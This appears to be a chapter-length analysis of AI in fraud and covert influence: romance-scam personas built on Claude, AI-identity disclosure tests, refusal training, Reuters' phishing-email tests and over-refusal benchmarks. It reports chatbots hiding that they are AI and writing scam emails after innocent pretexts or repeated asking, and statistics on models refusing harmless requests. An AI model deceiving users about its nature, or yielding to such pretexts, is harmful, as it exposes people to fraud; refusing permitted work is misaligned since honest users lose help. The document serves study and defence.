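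However, the collection of 83 contained no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged every charming stranger would also have scored 100%. This is a concern because the system detected scams by the sixth message, when there may be little to go on except that a stranger with an impressive job is being friendly. Adnan and colleagues did measure false alarms in a separate mixed set, where their system caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged four of 150 honest conversations (2.7%). It also wrongly flagged five of 76 honest conversations that began the way scams often do (6.6%). But most of the 150 came from general dialogue collections, and the 76 covered situations such as wrong numbers, recruiters and bank alerts. Neither set included honest flirting on a dating site or role-play with a companion app, which a provider would need to tell apart from romance fraud.

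Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most conversations are honest. If one in 1,000 conversations is a scam, a detector with the accuracy reported for the mixed set would catch about 98 of the 100 scams in 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 2,700 honest conversations. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the detector only showed a warning that the user could ignore, but automatic blocking would make a companion app unusable.

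The argument fails because a fraudulent conversation need not contain anything that an honest one doesn't. Suppose a woman on an honest companion app and a woman on one of the studio's dating apps have the same chat, word for word, with the same character. The first knows that the character is a program, while the second believes that he is an engineer in Denver. As with the honest and fraudulent charity letters, no filter that reads only the text can tell the two apart, so it will either block a legitimate product or let the fraud through.

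The two scams that Adnan and colleagues' system missed contained very little for a detector to find. One chat read like a familiar personal conversation and never reached an investment, a payment, a link or a request for secrecy. The other broke off after a wrong-number opening. A model that hands its victims over to humans before money comes up will produce many such chats.

The filters can still catch a fraudster who has the model ask for money or whose prompt openly describes the scheme. Blocking one chat may achieve little if the operator has thousands of others and spare accounts, so providers also look for patterns across accounts. The studio's 4,700 personas all moved through the same stages and had instructions not to reveal what they were, so they would look much more suspicious as a group than individually.

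A detector on the victim's side is in a better position than the provider's filter, which cannot detect what the victim believes. Adnan and colleagues designed their detector for the person receiving the messages, who knows what the app promised. Someone who believes they are dating a human can act on a warning that they may not be.

### Requiring the model to admit that it is an AI

If the fraud depends on a false belief about who is speaking, the most direct remedy is for the model to correct that belief. Many people expect commercial chatbots to do this when asked. Gressel and colleagues put their agent's instructions into GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. One sentence in the instructions, about keeping the conversation human-like without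 revealing the AI, had been enough to override the models' training.

Results from later tests are more mixed. *RealityTest* (2026) asked 17 text models and six speech models about their identity in various languages and scenarios. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in 13% of cases and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 92% of cases and its Opus 4.6 in 66%, while Google's models had some of the lowest rates. Companies can evidently train models to disclose that they are AI, but not all had done so consistently.

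Disclosure rates also depend on the developer's instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gave 16 open-weight models roles such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser and asked about their expertise. Adding an instruction to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. An honest developer can easily add that instruction, but a fraudster will add the opposite one, so the relevant test for fraud is whether a model still discloses that it is an AI when instructed not to.

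*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes making disclosure part of the model's own behaviour. It concentrates on direct questions such as "Are you an AI?" to leave room for immersive role-play. This would protect victims who ask plainly, but many will not, and those who are happy may not want to ask at all. The volunteer who wondered whether the partner was using AI to write replies asked a slightly different question, which a model could evade. The operator's software also sits between the model and the victim and could block an honest answer. A legal duty to disclose adds a penalty, but it may not do much to deter people who are already committing fraud.

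Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users give their partners small tasks that humans do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting. Tests like this go out of date as models improve. A live video call used to be a better check, but the studio had hired real people to appear on such calls, and insiders told the researchers that scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software on short ones.

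### Checking the app and the payments

The system prompt hid the dating app's advertising from Claude, but an app store can read the advertising and a model provider can read the prompt. Comparing the two would have shown that the studio promised users humans but gave them Claude. Providers could ask any customer that runs romantic personas for its app's name and a description of what it tells users. This would be a modest burden for an honest companion company. It would work less well on a customer like the studio, which reached Claude largely through many throwaway accounts and through resellers in China, who hide the app from the provider.

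The studio had prepared for the reviews that app stores conduct before releasing apps. Its documents described a part of the interface that switched on only during review. The developers varied the internal names in their code so that automated checks would not link the apps, and they could keep a browser that sent payments to outside processors hidden until the review was over.

Apple has since tightened its rules, though for other reasons. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of developer news from autumn 2026, announced that developers must declare whether an app includes dating or relationship features. The requirement took effect for new submissions on November 16, 2026, and covers all apps from January 12, 2027. It is an age-rating measure that gives these apps a minimum rating of 18+. It would do little for the studio's victims, because the same declaration covers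 both connections between real people and romance with a virtual companion. If the two had separate labels, a developer in the studio's position would have to either admit the truth or lie to Apple in writing, and the lie would at least give Apple a simple reason to remove the app.

Apple also restated its ban on apps that change after approval, and said it had closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse the previous year. That is a lot of enforcement, but the figure doesn't measure what share of the fraud Apple catches. According to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026), Apple removed 19 apps with hidden deepfake tools after an investigation exposed a network built to evade its review. Testing apps only before approval invites this kind of evasion. Checking them again later from an ordinary user's account, and buying some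 coins, would be a better test of what customers get.

Payments may be the hardest part of the fraud to disguise, because a scammer can avoid mentioning money in the conversation but still has to collect it. In "Date Bait", victims made increasingly large bank transfers or digital wallet payments, a pattern that a bank could notice without reading the messages. The studio's customers would be harder to spot, since small coin purchases look like those in any mobile game. A better clue there might be where the money goes, such as payments from 20 apparently unrelated apps reaching the same few accounts. Anthropic gave its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, but its account of the case doesn't mention a bank or payment company.

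## How a chatbot decides whether to refuse

A chatbot can refuse to write a scam email before the fraud begins, while app stores and banks can usually stop a fraud only once it is under way. No employee reads the request before the model responds, so the outcome depends largely on how the developer trained the model months earlier.

### Rules, examples and rewards

OpenAI has described how it trained o1 and o3 to refuse requests. Both models came before GPT-5 and write out their reasoning before they answer. For each category of risk, such as illicit behaviour or hate, the company started with a written policy on which answers were acceptable.

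OpenAI then generated example answers by giving a model a user's request and the relevant policy, telling it to consult the policy, and recording its reasoning and answer. Another model filtered out unsafe answers. OpenAI removed the policy from the remaining examples and trained the new model on them. Because the reasoning in these examples still cited the policy, the new model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In an example from a later version of this training, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model's reasoning identifies this as a request for help with theft, and its answer declines and suggests saving up.

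In the last stage, reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers to many more requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

OpenAI's old policy treated each request as either safe or unsafe. If a prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did, the policy called for an outright refusal, often worded as a stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from the older GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical.

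A model trained this way can react more to suspicious wording than to danger. OpenAI gave o3 two versions of its question about igniting fireworks, both asking for the same figures. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it read like a blunt request for help setting something off.

### Grading the answer instead of the question

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is the product:

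*r* = *h* × *s*

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful instead. Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details (the scores here are invented). A scam email might get *h* = 1 for helpfulness but *s* = 0 for safety, giving it an overall score of 0. A bare apology is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 overall. A refusal that offers to write a warning about such emails might get *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, for an overall score of 0.5. Training pushes the model towards offering the warning.

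The formula is weak in the middle of the scale. A draft that breaks the rules only slightly, with *s* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.9, would earn 0.54, narrowly more than the safe refusal. Which response scores higher therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader marks partial violations. OpenAI reports that clear or severe violations get stronger penalties.

The written policy changed too. The test is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not a practical guide. Intent still matters when a user states a clear plan to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

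OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and ten points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. In a more controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe overall on malicious ones. The model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, the category closest to fraud, although OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe.

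People who judged answers about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. In the better-controlled experiment, the corresponding safety figures were 90% and 87%.

In that experiment, helpfulness on malicious prompts, as scored by an automated grader, also rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores one point and a refusal with some safety advice scores two, so a model can gain a point just by adding such advice to its refusals.

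Leaving out detail does little to make a scam email safe, since a vaguer version may work just as well. When Reuters asked the newly released GPT-5 for fundraising emails that would deceive older people, the model declined and called the idea a scam. After the tester persisted, it wrote three "ethical, persuasive fundraising" emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links. OpenAI's training rewards a refusal that comes with a constructive alternative, but here the alternative was much the same as what the model had just refused to write. One exchange isn't enough to establish that the new training caused this, and OpenAI declined to comment on the results. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive suggestions.

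### Nine phishing emails and 108 volunteers

The exchange with GPT-5 was part of an investigation that Reuters published in September 2025. Its reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to write phishing emails, which would trick older people into revealing sensitive information. The chatbots mostly refused when a request was obviously fraudulent, but they often complied when the reporters stated an innocent purpose. Four also gave detailed advice on running a scam campaign from start to finish.

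The chatbots' refusals were inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then fulfilled it in a new chat a few minutes later. Gemini refused one journalist and helped another with a similar email on the same day. Developers usually build some randomness into how a model generates text, so a refusal is better understood as a probability than as a fixed rule. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. After hearing about the results, Google said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards.

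To test the emails, Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University. From several dozen emails, the reporters picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. Heiding sent them to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that each volunteer received one to three emails and that 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The study left out Gemini because there were too few volunteers to test six chatbots.

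| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

The table has too few clicks to show which chatbot writes the most persuasive scam emails, and Reuters says it didn't design the study to compare them. Meta AI's emails got eight clicks and ChatGPT's got none, but if the two sets were equally persuasive, Meta AI's emails would still get all eight clicks by chance about one time in 13. Click rates also don't measure refusals, because the table includes only emails that chatbots agreed to write.

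The study had no comparison group of human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the scam more effective. In an earlier study of university students, Heiding's team found that phishing emails from ChatGPT could work as well as those written by people. Reuters also cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their employees millions of simulated scam emails, of which 5.8% succeeded. The 11% in the Reuters study is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. Per email, the rate was about 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. Office workers and retired volunteers may react differently, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

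Choosing the most convincing emails probably raised the click rate. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. A click is only the start of a phishing attack. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of the test emails, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the charge.

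### Later tests of fraud requests

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a much larger test in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with police and policy experts to write conversations about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, each with 12 fixed messages covering a fraud from planning to expansion. They ran 20,088 differently configured tests on 14 models and graded how usable each answer was on a six-point scale. A refusal scored one, generic information scored two, and material that a criminal could use immediately scored four.

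Of all answers, 88.5% scored one or two, and 5.6% scored four or more. The researchers conclude that the models gave minimal practical help with complex fraud. Their findings seem to contradict Reuters's because the two tests measured different things. Mai and colleagues report how useful a typical answer was, while Reuters kept asking and picked the best results, which is closer to what a criminal would do. The institute's test also concentrated on advice and materials, so it wouldn't capture much of the benefit a scam centre gets from having its messages translated all day.

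Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their guardrails. They gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time. A summary of the study, the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, describes the most harmful answers as "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weakened or missing guardrails. That looks overstated given the study's own figures. Even if the two uncensored models had taken a seventh of the tests, they would account for less than 60% of the ready-to-use answers, though some of the rest could have come from other open-weight models. Still, safety training affected the scores more than a model's size or age did.

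The researchers asked for the same information twice, once with an openly criminal aim and once with an innocent explanation. The innocent version scored 0.86 points higher on average. The gap was largest for identity theft, where the score rose from 1.17 to 1.89, still below the level of generic information.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. More recent results come from the developers and usually cover many kinds of harm together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, pools results from 16 policy areas and seven languages. When the company sent the model single harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of its answers were harmless. In the company's own app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Neither figure includes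 the separate monitoring that Anthropic applies in production. The system prompt cut the failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%, which matters for operators like the dating-app studio, who write their own system prompts.

Anthropic's reviewers also read longer conversations with Fable 5.1. They found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had earlier refused. A legitimate-sounding explanation could make it more willing to help, as the Reuters reporters had found with older models.

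### The cost of refusing too much

Training a model to reject anything that resembles fraud would eliminate most of these failures, but it would turn away other honest users as well as fundraisers. Proofpoint's millions of simulated scam emails came from employers training their staff, and a bank running such an exercise needs a convincing fake. A novelist may need to write letters from a con man that would plausibly fool a widow. A charity for older people might want sample scam messages for a leaflet, and a genuine debt collector has to write final demands that sound a lot like a swindler's.

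The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. To measure it, researchers send the model prompts that look dangerous but aren't, and label each answer as a refusal or not. But people may disagree about which prompts are harmless, and simple software that looks for phrases like "I can't" miscounts refusals. GPT-5 mini, for instance, often opens with a phrase like that and then answers the question.

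*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an outside measurement, from August 2026, of how often six models refuse requests. Jordan sent the models thousands of prompts from public tests and counted a response as a refusal only if two other AI models agreed that it was one. The table gives the refusal rates for two sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones.

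| Model | XSTest (harmless, older) | FalseReject (harmless, newer) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15.7% | 80.8% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 82.2% |

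These figures include only refusals the models wrote themselves. Separate classifiers blocked more prompts, mainly for Opus 5, where they stopped another 13.0% of FalseReject and 34.6% of HarmBench. The low figures for Opus 5 on harmful prompts therefore understate how many the whole product blocks or refuses.

Current models have almost stopped refusing the harmless prompts in XSTest, but they still decline many of those in FalseReject, which was designed to be harder. The choice of prompts can greatly affect the measured rate of over-refusal. Anthropic's own test, run on the API without the additional safeguards, put the rate for Opus 5 at 0.09%, while FalseReject put it at 15.7%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 0% on the API and 0.34% in its app. None of these figures measures how often a chatbot declines ordinary users' honest requests. FalseReject deliberately collects awkward cases,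 and the score of zero suggests that Anthropic's test has become too easy to reveal the remaining errors.

Refusals in Jordan's test were more consistent than the Reuters chats might suggest. When Jordan sent each refused harmless prompt four more times, only about 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and answers. These percentages are rough because they change a lot with how disagreements between the two judges are handled.

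Models that refuse more harmful requests generally refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 between the two, where 1 would mean that both rankings of the models were the same. But the tradeoff varies between models. In Jordan's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini refused the same share of the harmful StrongREJECT prompts, yet Gemini refused almost ten percentage points fewer of the harmless FalseReject prompts. Better training can evidently reduce one error, whether answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, without increasing the other by as much.

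Over-refusal also varies by subject. In *SSP-Bench*, models wrongly refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, the category closest to fraud. Rates can be much higher in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), 19 models received identical biology research prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In *BioTIER* (2026), by contrast, most of 52 models answered more than 98% of harmless biology prompts, and Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models accounted for nearly all of the serious over-refusal. Companies seem to tolerate more mistaken refusals where they fear a catastrophe, so a novelist writing about a con man is probably less likely to be refused than a virologist asking about research.

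Companies also have a commercial incentive to make their chatbots help. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that companies have to balance enforcing their rules too strictly against enforcing them too loosely to keep their products competitive. Customers' complaints give a company a one-sided picture of its errors, because users notice when a chatbot refuses to help with a leaflet but rarely notice when it helps a stranger write a scam.

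### When the request gives nothing away

Many of the failures above seem to come from misjudging intent, and better judgement would prevent some of them. Mai and colleagues call for safeguards that detect harmful intent across long conversations. In one of their tests, a reasoning model refused to answer a question because the sequence of earlier ones "strongly indicates malicious intent", but in another run with the same prompt it gave technical details. A model that detected the pattern every time would be harder to use for planning a fraud step by step. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to ask what a requested item was for before starting work, which may catch a careless fraudster but not one who lies about the purpose.

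The harder case is a single request that contains no sign of intent, such as the donation letter that a charity and a fraudster might both want. Probability theory explains why cleverness doesn't help here. The odds that the sender is a fraudster, after the model has read the request, are

odds before reading × (how often fraudsters send this text ÷ how often honest people send it)

If fraudsters and honest people send the same text equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose one in 1,000 people who want donation letters is a fraudster. However carefully the chatbot reads that text, the chance that the sender is a fraudster is still one in 1,000. Fraudsters can also bring the fraction closer to 1 by copying what honest people write.

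Heiding and Lermen tested six models with requests that included some mentioning no crime, such as one for a message in which a grandchild in distress asks a grandparent for money. They counted a model as having failed if it wrote the message. That is a reasonable way to find out what a scammer could get, but a model trained to pass the test would also refuse to help a real grandchild who had lost a wallet abroad and didn't know how to ask for money.

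The developer therefore has to decide how to treat everyone who sends the same request. If one sender in 1,000 is a fraudster, refusing is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in that one case is more than 999 times the average harm it does to an honest user. This is doubtful for a donation letter, because the fraudster can easily write one or use another chatbot. But few honest people need an email that impersonates the tax authority and threatens legal action, so a developer can train the model to refuse that request without judging anyone's intent. Four of the six chatbots nevertheless wrote such an email for Reuters.

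Safe completions can help when an honest user needs less than a fraudster. A novelist's scene can describe a con man's letter and quote a line or two, which is enough for the reader but not for a scam. A bank that wants to test its staff is harder to help, because it needs an email that would fool people.

The bank can, however, prove who it is. Anthropic already offers vetted organisations Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in biology, and it could do something similar for companies that run phishing exercises. The ordinary product could then refuse requests for phishing emails more firmly. This wouldn't do much for a small charity that wants one letter, since it is unlikely to apply for special access.

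## False content written to order for covert campaigns

Political propaganda can be as hard to recognise from its text as a fraudulent donation letter. In a Kenyan case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The minister's press office might have wanted the same tweets, but this user also told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The user ordered tweets for retail brands in the same way, and so was probably a marketer who had taken on some political work.

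The tweets were part of a covert influence operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind it or what they intend. Such operations differ from open propaganda, which doesn't hide its source, and from honest error, which isn't meant to deceive. When the Russian state broadcaster RT runs a slanted story under its own name, viewers can take the source into account. A newspaper that misquotes a minister may spread a falsehood, but it believes the story and will normally correct it.

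A covert operation can deceive readers even with accurate articles, by publishing them under an invented journalist's name and hiding the client who paid for them. Most of the operations below mixed true and false material.

The same person can also produce both open and covert propaganda. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media, including RT and several branches of the news agency Sputnik. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to produce Russian-language articles from Moldovan news, polls and social media posts. The stories then appeared in a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets. Readers could see that Sputnik had published a story, but not that the outlets seeming to confirm it independently had taken it from the same source. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor also amplified fabricated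 claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu.

### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve, let alone whether it changed anyone's vote. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed rating operations by something easier to observe, which is how far their content travels between platforms and between communities. Ben Nimmo later investigated influence operations for OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use the scale. It has six categories:

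1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads in several communities on several platforms.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream news outlets carry it.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

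The Kenyan tweets rated a 1, because they never got beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers on X.

The categories are based on where an operation's content spreads, not how many people see it. A story in a small newspaper can put an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a post that a million people see on one platform might rate only Category 2.

### Nearly nine thousand articles

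Anthropic traced the account with the largest output in its report to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators registered the web addresses of about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and used Claude to fill the sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

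Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote real journalists' work for others. The operators might have it turn one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none. The software required a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the same site, to improve the site's search ranking. Chatbots that search the web may also retrieve such pages. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists.

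The network exposed itself on September 11, 2025, when its supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but can't identify them. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, although the 318 articles it counted about the country make up less than 4% of the total. The followers are better evidence, since most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo.

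Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible engagement, and it rated the operation a 2. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the sites could build a real audience. That may be true, but the sites had already published thousands of articles by then, and a few thousand more might have drawn just as little engagement.

A more elaborate operation targeted Malaysia. The operators used Claude to build a platform that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to race, religion and royalty. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. It "warmed up" new accounts by having them behave normally before they joined a campaign, and operators could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime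 minister's account. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform and advertised it as "military-grade", but doesn't identify the client.

The platform also had a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", which rewrote Malaysian journalism and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets after removing any sign of their origin. The operators had Claude work on dossiers that made accusations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups, though Claude's own research found no support for them. The software's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but the company sold fake popularity and had an incentive to inflate the figures it showed clients. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached real communities, and rated this operation a 2 as well.

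In the third case, a single person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py", which sent requests to Claude through 29 accounts in rotation. Each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions of images for another AI model to generate. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. Other software turned the output into audio and video, and a script could schedule YouTube uploads a month ahead.

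The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough that "even village people understand", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party funded or directed the work.

Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels. But it found no evidence that the content reached a wider audience beyond those accounts, and it could not identify all the channels that had published the material. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms without any sign of reaching real communities, yet it got a 2. Under Nimmo's definitions, the Bangladeshi operation would deserve the higher rating only if its channels had real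 followings in different communities. Anthropic doesn't report that they did, so a difference of one category between two cases means little.

### Getting into real news outlets

The operators of a covert campaign in the Central African Republic already had an FM radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts for the station. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that also tipped off Anthropic, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

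Claude also helped manage staff by drafting employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. This operation rated a 4. The operators used Telegram channels as well as a station that Wagner had set up, and local news outlets carried the content. The station alone would be weak evidence of a breakout. An Iranian opposition network that relied mainly on its own media, including television and radio, rated only a 2.

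OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that got material into outlets they didn't own. The company called the first "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", a persona who supposedly led a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI concluded that a group in Russia controlled it. The group's messages covered wages, hiring and firing, but the local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They did the research in good faith and produced most of the centre's material themselves.

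The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

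The campaign's greatest success came from an email that the operators claimed to have sent to schools while posing as an education authority in Lima. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. Because of that response, OpenAI placed the campaign, "Dark Clark", in Category 5, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted.

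ChatGPT's part was modest. The operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings with it. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. In their reports, the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against public sources.

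The second campaign, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran and relied more on a chatbot's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. It could not identify who was behind the campaign, but thought it looked like the work of a firm for hire.

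One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News report cited by NPR. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

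The same operators used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the comments a 2 and the articles a 4.

| Operation | Main use of the chatbot | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| French-run fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
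| Malaysian election platform | Software, rewritten news and dossiers | 2 |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |
| Central African radio | Scripts, posts and staff management | 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Mostly internal reports | 5 |

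The operation that published almost 9,000 articles spread less far than one whose biggest success began with an email. Part of this difference comes from the rating scale, which gives an operation at least a 4 once mainstream outlets carry its content. OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If reach is measured by these ratings, that pattern is also partly true by definition.

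### What AI-written text adds

View counts don't depend on the scale of a campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI described an operation it called "Fish Food", which used ChatGPT to produce posts for Rybar, a Russian network, and for X and Telegram accounts not openly linked to it. Some of these posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a major reason. The posts in a batch also differed in content, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the same model wrote both the widely viewed posts and the ones that got little attention.

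Nimmo had said in 2024, when OpenAI published its first reports on influence operations, that AI could increase output and improve translations but didn't solve the problem of distribution. "You can generate the content", he told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), but without a credible way to put it in front of people "you're going to struggle".

The later cases mostly bear this out, and many operators seem to have understood it, since they tried to use someone else's audience or reputation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that created fake American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed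 experts who had died before its founding. One living author didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

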